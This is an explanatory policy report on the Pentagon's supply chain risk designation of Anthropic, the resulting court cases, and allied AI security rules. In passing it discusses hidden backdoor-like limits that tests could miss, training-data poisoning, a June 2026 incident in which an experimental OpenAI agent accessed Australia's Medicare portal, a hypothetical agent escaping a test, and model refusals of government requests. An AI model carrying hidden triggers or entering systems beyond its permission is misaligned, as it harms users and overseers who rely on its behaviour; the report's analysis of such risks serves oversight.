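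In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. From December he exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amodei also made his case publicly in an essay and a newspaper interview. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

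Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

### From a social media post to a formal designation

On 27 February, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a security risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer that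 supplies the military from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

The formal reasons came afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He wrote that the risk had grown when the company insisted on its terms, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed the determinations under both laws on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letters on 4 March. That morning, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

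On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days and to extend the ban to defence contractors. Civilian agencies had already begun to follow the president's order. The GSA took Claude off its shared AI platform, the Treasury stopped using it, and the agency that looks after nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

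### Two lawsuits and two results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges to this kind of FASCSA decision go directly to the D.C. Circuit. The section 3252 designation and the two social media orders went to the district court in California. The cases then developed as follows:

- **26 March:** Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the section 3252 designation and both orders. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the two sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.
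- **8 April:** The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation during the case, without deciding whether it was lawful. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial control of military AI purchases "during an active military conflict".
- **3 June:** The Pentagon reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it. Anthropic filed a second petition to protect its position, as reported by Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, and the court joined it to the first.
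- **27 August:** Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.
- **25 September:** The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one.
- **13 October:** Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

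The full D.C. Circuit had not announced by late November whether it would rehear the case. Requests for rehearing rarely succeed, but a dissent and a conflicting ruling in California improve the odds. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

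### Can a supplier be a risk without meaning harm?

The government's best argument is that a commander who plans around a tool has to know that it will work, but the company that trains the tool decides what it will refuse to do. This argument does not assume that Anthropic wishes the military ill. Thayer (2026), writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for a think tank that supports the administration, says that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a tool that missions depend on.

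Two of the three appeals judges accepted a version of this argument. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he pointed to cases where Claude had refused government users' requests. He also cited a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation.

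Anthropic answered that it could not interfere with a model once the Pentagon was running it, and Lin found this undisputed. The company could not open, alter or shut down a deployed copy, or see what users asked. Any new version had to pass the Pentagon's tests before going into service. Lin also looked at the best-documented refusals, which occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency had been using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government one, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

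The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* quotes Anthropic as saying that the government instead argued the company might secretly build limits into a future model and the Pentagon's tests might miss them.

This fallback is technically plausible. A tester would notice a general refusal to help with surveillance as soon as they asked for such help, but could miss a limit that worked only in rare circumstances, like a backdoor. However, any developer could build in such a limit, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models. OpenAI has said that it runs and updates the filters on its classified service, which gives it more control over a tool in use than Anthropic had. The Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic set the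 company apart, so the cases depend largely on whether distrust is enough to justify barring a supplier.

### The words of the two laws

Anthropic's reading fits section 3252 much better. The risk has to come from an "adversary", and the statute lists "subvert" after sabotage and malicious functions. Lin held that these words describe covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a negotiation. She reasoned that the law would hardly limit the secretary if stubbornness over contract terms made a supplier an adversary.

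FASCSA's wording is more favorable to the government. It refers to "any person" instead of an adversary and to "manipulate" instead of "subvert". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it, whatever the developer's motives. It also helps the government that Congress applied "maliciously" only to introducing unwanted functions and not to the other verbs.

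But the majority's reading has few natural limits. Every supplier decides how its product works, and many products have restrictions that some customer would like removed. In a passage quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, Anthropic argues that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress was concerned with sabotage by foreign adversaries, not with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

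The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) applies the ruling to a hypothetical cloud company that threatens to cut off a service if the government doesn't pay its bills. The company clearly controls the product and could disrupt its operation. Treating it as a national security risk would be absurd, but the majority's definition of "manipulate" does not obviously exclude it. Its protection would have to come from the other findings that FASCSA requires, especially that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would be enough.

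The government's case looks weakest on these requirements. The Pentagon could have ended Anthropic's contract, or required by contract that no new version go into service without its approval. In a national security memorandum of June 2026, Trump told agencies to obtain such approval rights. Lin found no sign in the record that Hegseth had considered alternatives, although Hegseth had signed a statement that none were available. The government replied that ending its own contracts would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. That is a sensible reason for a wider measure, but Michael did not mention it in his memo. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless accepted Hegseth's finding.

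### Punishment or a failed negotiation

The two courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motive. The First Amendment prevents the government from punishing a company for its opinions, but it does not require the Pentagon to buy a product on terms it dislikes. The D.C. majority agreed that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech, but it attributed the designation to the company's refusal of an essential contract term, not to those statements.

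Lin thought the record supported the opposite conclusion. Anthropic had held its contract position for two years without anyone calling it a risk, and the threat came only after the dispute became public. Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth wrote of its "arrogance". Michael's memo cited the company's statements to the press as a reason for distrust. The orders to civilian agencies and to contractors' unrelated businesses also went well beyond protecting military systems.

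Michael's "very close" email is hard to explain if he believed that Anthropic might sabotage weapons. It is easier to explain if the Pentagon cared mainly about the contract term. That would support the D.C. majority on motive but undermine the claim of an urgent danger. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is weaker evidence than Lin suggested, because a tool can be both valuable and risky to depend on, and officials may sensibly worry most about losing essential tools.

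Anthropic had no chance to answer the Pentagon's reasons before Hegseth acted. Lin held that this violated the company's right to due process, since it could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to deployed models. The D.C. majority accepted the Pentagon's claim of urgency, noting that war with Iran began within days, and pointed out that Anthropic got to respond later. It also considered the missing steps harmless because an earlier reply would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Under that reasoning, officials who have already made up their minds have less incentive to listen. Anthropic argues in its petition that the reasoning also conflicts with the court's own due process precedents.

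### What contractors may still use

Lin's permanent injunction blocks the president's order, the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. The FASCSA designation remains in force. Contractors therefore have to keep Claude out of work for the Pentagon, but they may use it in unrelated business. Civilian agencies may buy it, as the GSA's agreement of October 2026 shows, but no court has ordered any agency to.

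The limits of Pentagon work are harder to define. Two FAR clauses that carry FASCSA restrictions may require a contractor to find out where it uses Anthropic's products, directly or indirectly, and report this to the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects disputes over administrative work to depend on the facts of each contract. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members did not know what to do about work already produced with Claude. If an engineer used Claude to write part of a logistics program last year, a cautious company might rewrite that code, though this would protect the Pentagon from very little because the program does not run Claude.

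National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the designation as an active requirement and to check carefully what they would be confirming in any certificate.

### The cost of replacing a supplier

Replacing a model costs more than a new subscription. Staff have to rewrite the instructions and software that connect it to their systems, test the results and obtain a new security approval. The 180-day deadline left little time for this work. Some companies outside defence also switched. Before Lin's first injunction, one Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year changed to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

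Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. The government replied that the company had continued to grow. Lin gave that growth little weight because her injunction was already protecting Anthropic by then. However, the estimate is the company's own and assumes that the blocked orders take effect again.

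Excluding Anthropic also leaves the Pentagon with three of the four frontier developers to which it gave awards in 2025. The May agreements brought in more companies, but several of those mainly supply cloud computing or chips. The remaining developers can bargain harder because they face less competition, although they know that Anthropic was excluded after refusing a term. A weakness common to their models would affect more of the Pentagon's work. However, Anthropic was the first frontier developer on classified networks, and replacing it pushed the Pentagon to rely less on one company.

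The government has found it difficult to stop working with Anthropic entirely. Lin cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the company's Mythos model in the spring. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which 17 former officials used the Pentagon's interest in Mythos as an example of what the government could lose by excluding the company. The D.C. majority called the continuing work with Anthropic limited.

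### Whether developers will report weaknesses

Two pending Senate bills, S. 4656 and S. 5601, would require reports on vulnerabilities and model behaviour, and these reports could also support a designation. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit counted refusals against the company even though it had already corrected them, and Michael treated an executive's question about an operation as a reason for distrust. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that even a corrected fault might later be used against their client.

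The threat of exclusion is more likely to discourage developers from reporting doubtful cases, such as a model that sometimes ignores instructions in a test. It might not lead them to hide a theft, since concealment could break the contract and would look far worse if discovered. In a doubtful case, an engineer may want to warn the Pentagon that the model is unsuitable for a task, while a manager worries that the warning will sound like a refusal. The former officials also fear that developers will build in fewer safeguards if any limit the Pentagon dislikes can lead to exclusion. Nobody has yet shown that a developer withheld a report or removed a safeguard because of the case.

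Congress could extend the House draft's protection for good-faith reports to cover supply chain designations, at least while the company is fixing the problem. The protection would need an exception for reports that reveal foreign control or an infiltrated workforce, because the Pentagon may have to remove such a supplier at once.

### A Chinese model inside another product

H.R. 10670, a pending House bill, would ban Chinese open-weight models. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. For the Pentagon, the ban would largely overlap with section 1532, which already covers developers based in China whether or not they publish their weights.

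The comparison with Huawei is imperfect because a manufacturer of network equipment often keeps access to it through maintenance and updates, while the developer of a downloaded model has no access to the customer's copy. Data sent to the model stays on the customer's servers. The remaining danger is that the weights could contain a backdoor or a political slant. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking in CAISI's tests does not rule out a backdoor, because CAISI was not searching for one.

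Enforcing either ban is difficult because a company can download a Chinese model, fine-tune it, give it a new name and sell it inside its own product. What an inspector can discover depends on the access the seller allows:

- **With the weights**, the inspector can compare the model's internal structure, its vocabulary of tokens and the numbers themselves with those of published models. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, so the relationship is usually visible.
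- **With access only through a service**, the inspector can send the same questions to both models and look for shared oddities in their answers. This is weaker evidence, because unrelated models may have learned from the same text. Asking the model who made it proves little, since models sometimes give the wrong developer's name.
- **If the seller distilled a Chinese model**, the new model and the original may have no weights in common. The seller's training records may then be the only good evidence.

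It is also unclear when an altered model stops counting as Chinese. Section 1532 extends to "successor" AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer affiliates, which Freshfields warns could raise complex questions. If an American company fine-tunes a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek has partly developed the resulting product. The case for calling a model a successor is much weaker if the company only trained it on some of DeepSeek's answers.

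A prime contractor may not know which model its subcontractor's tool uses, and the subcontractor may rent the tool from another company. The prime contractor's certificate could therefore be wrong if the information it received was wrong or incomplete. The Pentagon could require every company in the chain to name the models its product is built on, and reserve the right to inspect the weights of those used in sensitive work. Companies that rent a closed model could name it but not provide its weights, so the Pentagon would need the developer's cooperation to inspect them.

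## What other governments require

American developers also sell their models abroad, so several governments' rules can apply to the same weights and staff. The United Kingdom sets security terms mainly through defence contracts, while the European Union regulates the model regardless of who buys it. Australia has announced binding rules but has not yet passed them. NATO and the allied security agencies have issued principles and advice.

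| | UK defence contracts | EU AI Act and its code for general-purpose models | Australia's planned rules | NATO principles and joint guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force | Act in force; code voluntary | Announced, not law | Advice; no legal force over companies |
| Who is covered | Defence ministry staff, and suppliers through their contracts | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia | Allied governments, and organisations that choose to follow the advice |
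| Security measures | Cyber controls set by the contract's risk, plus evidence about the AI | Protection of weights, staff checks and security testing | Not yet settled | Trusted data sources, access controls, monitoring of agents |
| Who checks | Project teams, suppliers themselves and outside certifiers | The EU's AI Office | A new regulator and independent evaluators | Each government or organisation for itself |
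| What must be reported | Cyber incidents covered by the contract | Serious incidents, within two to 15 days under the code | Misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents; no deadline yet | Nothing |
| What is published | Policy and progress reports | Some summaries of safety and security reports | Not yet settled | The principles and advice |

### The United Kingdom: orders to officials and duties for suppliers

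British defence contractors' most binding cybersecurity duties come from a contract condition called DEFCON 658 and the standard behind it, Defence Standard 05-138. The Ministry of Defence assigns each contract a cyber risk level, and the supplier must meet the controls for that level. The supplier must also report cyber incidents and pass the requirements on to subcontractors that handle the relevant work. Suppliers have traditionally reported their own compliance through a questionnaire, but they can now seek certification from an outside assessor.

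Like CMMC, this scheme mainly protects the customer's information, so it has few rules on how a model behaves and may not cover theft of a general commercial model's weights.

The rules specific to AI are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. This directive binds the ministry's staff. A supplier has to meet its requirements only if officials put them into the contract, but the directive tells officials to ask for a good deal:

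- Suppliers must demonstrate that they are competent to deliver a product reliable enough for its intended use.
- If they build on other companies' software, including open-source software, they must explain why the result still deserves confidence.
- The origin of all training and test data must be documented, partly to ensure that no adversary has planted a vulnerability in it.

The last requirement is very hard to meet for a frontier model. Its developer may know which websites it collected but can't establish who wrote every page. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a simple backdoor. The directive allows staff to adapt requirements that a particular AI system can't meet, provided they assess and manage the added risk. Staff may also have to do extra testing themselves where a supplier's evidence is insufficient. If the remaining uncertainty is too great for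 the intended use, they must not adopt the system.

The ministry doesn't expect full compliance yet. The directive's cover note describes it as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools are still in development. A supplier could therefore face different demands from two project teams. The law firm Burges Salmon treats a separate handbook from the UK's Defence AI Centre as a sign of how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and prove that it works.

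The directive's scope depends on how a model is used. It covers a language model in a human resources application, but not a common office assistant if the risk from its output is low. The same commercial model could therefore need a detailed security case in one office and very little in another.

The British directive is clearer than DFARS about whether restrictions on training data also apply to the model. A model developed with classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data, and staff must consider whether combining many files calls for a higher classification. A developer that fine-tuned a model on secret British documents would have to protect the resulting weights as secret.

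The ministry must also test an updated model for both its old and new behaviour, to catch updates that improve one skill and damage another. This could be a heavy burden if a supplier changes its model every few weeks.

The Ministry of Defence publishes a report on how its Responsible AI Senior Officers, the officials who oversee AI in each part of the department, are carrying out the policy. The report covers the department's own work, so it offers little evidence about any particular supplier.

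#### The voluntary code and the European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and applies to both civilian and military suppliers. It covers risks that ordinary software standards can miss, including data poisoning and prompt injection. Its 13 principles apply from a system's design to its disposal. For example, developers should treat a major update as a new version and repeat security tests.

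The UK government wanted its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* to become an international standard. The code, published by the technology department (DSIT), sets out a plan to submit it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI has since issued a standard, EN 304 223, that builds on the code and on earlier British and American guidance. Wired-Gov reports that the UK will update its code to match, and the AI Standards Hub reports that the standard is now a European Norm.

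A European Norm has more standing than a national code because standards bodies across Europe must adopt it and withdraw conflicting national standards. Companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to. Defence ministries could cite EN 304 223 in their contracts, which would give suppliers one set of AI security requirements instead of one for each country.

Outside its contracts, the British government has little power over frontier developers. On 18 November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in the country's rules. They include the lack of a legal right of access to models, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous development or use. Without a right of access, the UK AI Security Institute depends on developers'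 cooperation to test unreleased models. The government doesn't have to propose any laws the committee recommends.

### The European Union: military uses are excluded, but the model may not be

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not cover AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army's targeting system is therefore outside the act, even if a private company built it.

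Despite this exclusion, a frontier developer must still follow the act's rules on general-purpose models. The exclusion applies to systems, which combine a model with an interface and other software, but the duties on general-purpose models fall on the company that places the model on the EU market. If a developer offers one model to banks, hospitals and the French army, the army's own planning tool may be exempt, but the developer still has duties for the underlying model because it also sells that model to civilians.

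A model that a developer trains for one defence ministry and never offers to anyone else would probably fall outside the EU AI Act, and a version supplied only to the Pentagon would not be on the EU market. Developers could therefore keep a military version under separate rules. But if the military version shares most of its weights with the commercial one, stealing either could help an attacker study both.

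A contractor that fine-tunes a model for a ministry doesn't normally take over the original developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the modification would need more than 10²⁵ operations. Most military fine-tuning would use far less.

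#### Security duties for the most capable models

The act's strictest model rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning their failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on.

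Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that don't sign must still comply, but have to show it in another way.

Under the code, each company sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. This minimum is close to RAND's security level 3. The code requires protection against the best state hackers only if the company expects them, though a developer of a very capable model could hardly deny expecting them.

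The code is more specific about how to protect weights than any US contract rule now in force. Companies agree to keep a register of the devices and places where they store unreleased weights, encrypt those weights and control who can copy them. They also agree to run background checks on people who could gain access, look for sabotage in training data and guard against a model copying itself to an outside system. Security teams test these defences, with help from outside reviewers where necessary. A company may use other methods if they achieve the same objectives.

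The code requires developers to protect a model's weights only if the weights are not public, because guarding them against theft serves no purpose once they are published.

#### What Brussels receives

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives a company's safety and security framework and a report on each covered model. The framework describes how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The report explains how the company applied the framework, including which security measures protect the model.

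The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A company has two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. The limit is 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment. The company must then send updates until the incident is resolved.

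Outsiders get much less information. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out details that would weaken security or reveal sensitive business information. It is reasonable to withhold a map of where the weights are stored, but harder to justify withholding the general class of attacker that a company says it can stop, since Anthropic has already published this without revealing its defences.

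The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request documents and other information, including about security, but it must state the purpose of each request and set a deadline. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model. The act doesn't require the Commission to publish its requests, so outsiders may not know which developers received one or what they had to explain.

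Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, several times the ceiling of OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon award. A developer could also give up Pentagon work more easily than it could leave the whole European market.

The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. If an unreleased agent escaped from a test and caused a serious incident, the developer might therefore have no legal duty in Europe to report it.

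### Australia: reporting after the Medicare breach

In one such incident in June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed Australia's Medicare statistics portal. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), OpenAI described the agent as an experimental model for internal training and evaluation that did not have all the safeguards of its public products.

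OpenAI learned of the breach in August and notified the government on 10 September through a public mailbox. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, took until 15 September to report it to the national cybersecurity centre. A legal duty to notify would have addressed the first delay, but the second happened inside the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing further delays and worries in Canberra.

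In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. They also acknowledged that the decision to notify was theirs, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A clear rule would spare them from guessing what each government expects, but their support doesn't show that they would accept a short deadline or a large fine.

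On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government had accepted every recommendation of a rapid review into the incident. He promised mandatory reporting and a regulator that could evaluate models and impose significant penalties. However, as EconoTimes points out, the review recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit, and it gives no start date. Officials will also consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, so none of these measures binds developers yet.

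A parliamentary committee has since added some detail. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the committee's 46 recommendations, which don't change current law. The committee wants clear reporting deadlines and evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. It also recommends that regulators should not be able to use information a company had to report about possible unauthorised activity to penalise that company. They could still impose a penalty based on what they found in an independent investigation.

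This protection would go further than the one in the US House draft, which covers only contract action. It could encourage an engineer's manager to report a doubtful case early. But a regulator might have to spend time rediscovering facts the company had already disclosed.

#### Little change in purchasing

Australia had security checks for AI products before the breach. The Department of Home Affairs had assessed products from OpenAI and Anthropic as suitable for "official" government information, a marking for routine material, according to iTnews' *Gov reveals AI plan as Home Affairs pursues industry briefings*. Suppliers that the department certified had also passed a check on foreign ownership. The department told agencies in a separate security notice that they didn't need the most advanced models to protect their networks, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics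 before buying into frontier AI*.

The measures announced since then mostly concern agencies' own defences. The review calls for AI training for staff, stronger basic security and fewer government systems reachable from the internet. This emphasis fits the review's subject, which the prime minister's department (PM&C) describes in its *Terms of Reference* as "Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident". The recommendations that EconoTimes describes don't add security conditions to purchases from AI developers.

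A purchasing rule alone would have been an incomplete response, because no Australian agency had bought or deployed the agent that entered the portal. But OpenAI does sell products to Australian agencies. Without waiting for the 2027 legislation, those agencies could require OpenAI by contract to report any incident in which one of its models, released or not, enters a government system. Such contracts would not cover developers that sell nothing to the government.

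### NATO and joint guidance

In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. It kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. Governability includes the ability to detect unintended behaviour and disengage a system. The principles are commitments by governments and do not specify how a contractor should encrypt its model weights or when it should report a theft.

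A company that works for NATO takes on firmer duties through its contract and the alliance's rules on classified information. National authorities normally handle security clearance for companies in their own country. NATO therefore does not have to inspect every supplier itself, but it depends on each member to do the checks properly.

The most practical allied advice on training data is *AI Data Security*, which the NSA, other US agencies and their counterparts in the UK, Australia and New Zealand published in May 2025. It recommends that organisations record where data came from, use digital signatures to detect unauthorised changes, encrypt the data and restrict access to it. It also covers data drift, in which the data a system receives in use gradually diverges from its training data, making its answers less reliable.

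The guidance describes an attack that a list of trusted websites would not prevent. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents itself. If a website's domain registration lapses, an attacker can buy the domain and put poisoned material there before the next download. A cryptographic hash of the original page would reveal the change.

Newer guidance deals with agents. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, referred organisations to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, by the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). The directorate itself recommends explicit limits on what agents may plan and do, logs of their actions, and a way to interrupt them. Unlike checks on training data, these steps would help an agency contain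 an agent after a successful prompt injection.

Neither document imposes obligations by itself, but a shared text makes it easier for allied ministries to ask for the same evidence. A developer that has documented its data once could reuse much of that work in several countries.

### Selling to several allies

Many differences between countries' rules create extra work but no real conflict. Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that someone has stolen weights from a system that also holds controlled Pentagon information. The developer must report to the Pentagon within 72 hours, by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Under the EU code, its first report is due by Saturday if it recognised the model's involvement on Monday. It can meet both deadlines by having the facts ready for Thursday, though it may have to fill in two forms.

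Secrecy could make the second report much harder. If the breach involved a classified American system, the Pentagon might forbid the developer from describing it to the AI Office. The AI Act requires European officials to keep sensitive information confidential, but that doesn't authorise a company to give them American secrets. The developer would need permission to report at least the facts about the commercial model, such as whether its weights had leaked. It would be better to agree on that permission in the contract than to negotiate it in the three days after a theft.

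Giving outside evaluators access raises a similar problem. Australia's committee wants them to have access similar to that of employees, while section 1513 in the US could lead to tighter limits on who may handle model weights. If the technology is under US export controls, showing it to a foreign evaluator may also require a licence. The committee suggests that developers that train their models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. American officials could then examine the weights and send the results to their Australian counterparts, if the US government agreed to share them.

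Updates can create a more direct conflict. The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk in its model or restrict its sale, while Trump's June 2026 memorandum calls for US approval of material changes to AI the military depends on. If the Commission ordered a developer to fix a dangerous flaw, the developer might have to leave the flaw in the Pentagon's version until US officials approved the change. Maintaining two versions could satisfy both governments, but the military would temporarily have the less safe one.

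The developer may also be unable to guarantee supply. JSP 936 recommends that British officials assess whether foreign export controls could stop them from maintaining, modifying or operating an AI system. The US controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 made that risk easier to imagine. A British unit that used such a model through an American cloud service could lose access if the US government restricted it. A unit running a copy on British servers could probably keep using it, but the developer might need US permission to send a security update.

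## What Congress and the public can learn about the contracts

Anyone can look up which companies supply the Pentagon with AI, the maximum value of each 2025 award, and how much money the Pentagon committed at signing. The Pentagon has also announced that the eight companies cleared for its classified networks accept "lawful operational use" of their products. It has not published the agreements, so outsiders don't know whether any of these companies must encrypt its model weights, vet its researchers or report a theft.

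OpenAI is a partial exception because it released some of the language of its classified deal on 28 February 2026. A group of legal advocates soon objected that the passages on autonomous weapons did nothing to constrain the Pentagon, as Warren (2026) recalled in a letter to seven other suppliers. By 3 March OpenAI had said that it was amending the contract. The company was also under other pressure, so the advocates' objection may not have caused the change, but they could criticise the wording only because OpenAI had released it. OpenAI did not release the security terms, so nobody can scrutinise them in the same way.

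### Why the terms are secret

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, with some exemptions. The strongest exemption, for classified information, would cover the layout of a secret network, the missions a model supports and probably the safeguards around the model on that network. It is a weaker reason to withhold the rules for a developer's unclassified training cluster, although officials could classify their own assessment of the cluster's weaknesses.

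A second exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made it easier to use in 2019 by ruling that a company need not show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. A developer could use this exemption to protect its prices or the design of its defences. A requirement to report stolen weights within 72 hours is harder to call a company secret, especially if the government wrote it.

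The public can learn less about other transaction agreements than about ordinary contracts. The Pentagon does not routinely post ordinary contracts in full, but anyone can read the standard DFARS clauses in them. Other transaction agreements need not include those clauses, so outsiders cannot work out their terms this way. For these agreements, the law also exempts some documents from FOIA for five years after the Pentagon receives them, namely proposals, as well as business plans and technical information submitted in confidence. A security plan that a developer attached to its proposal in 2025 could stay secret until 2030.

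The defence secretary may withhold unclassified information that would reveal vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's critical infrastructure, unless the public interest in releasing it outweighs the danger. This is the most sensible of the security exemptions, since a list of unrepaired faults would help an attacker.

These exemptions protect many details of a developer's defences, but they don't obviously cover every security duty in the contract. Agencies must release the parts of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, though requesters may have to sue to get them, as with the records of the Pentagon's dealings with four developers.

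FOIA does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. But a legislator who wants to see a contract still needs a way to make the Pentagon or the company hand it over.

### Senator Warren's letters

On 6 July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had already written twice about Grok, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for the full terms agreed with each of the eight companies and the changes the two sides had proposed during negotiations (Warren, 2026). She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether any had been offered narrower language than Anthropic, and what testing the Pentagon does to compare the companies' models. She also asked whether any official had discussed the award to Reflection with Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, but presented no evidence that this happened.

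The same day, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the heads of Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. She gave the seven companies until 20 July to provide their signed agreements, with any amendments, and to answer ten further questions. Her office's press release, *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026), urged them to publish the contracts in full. Warren had already sent a similar letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March and asked for answers by 6 April, according to her office.

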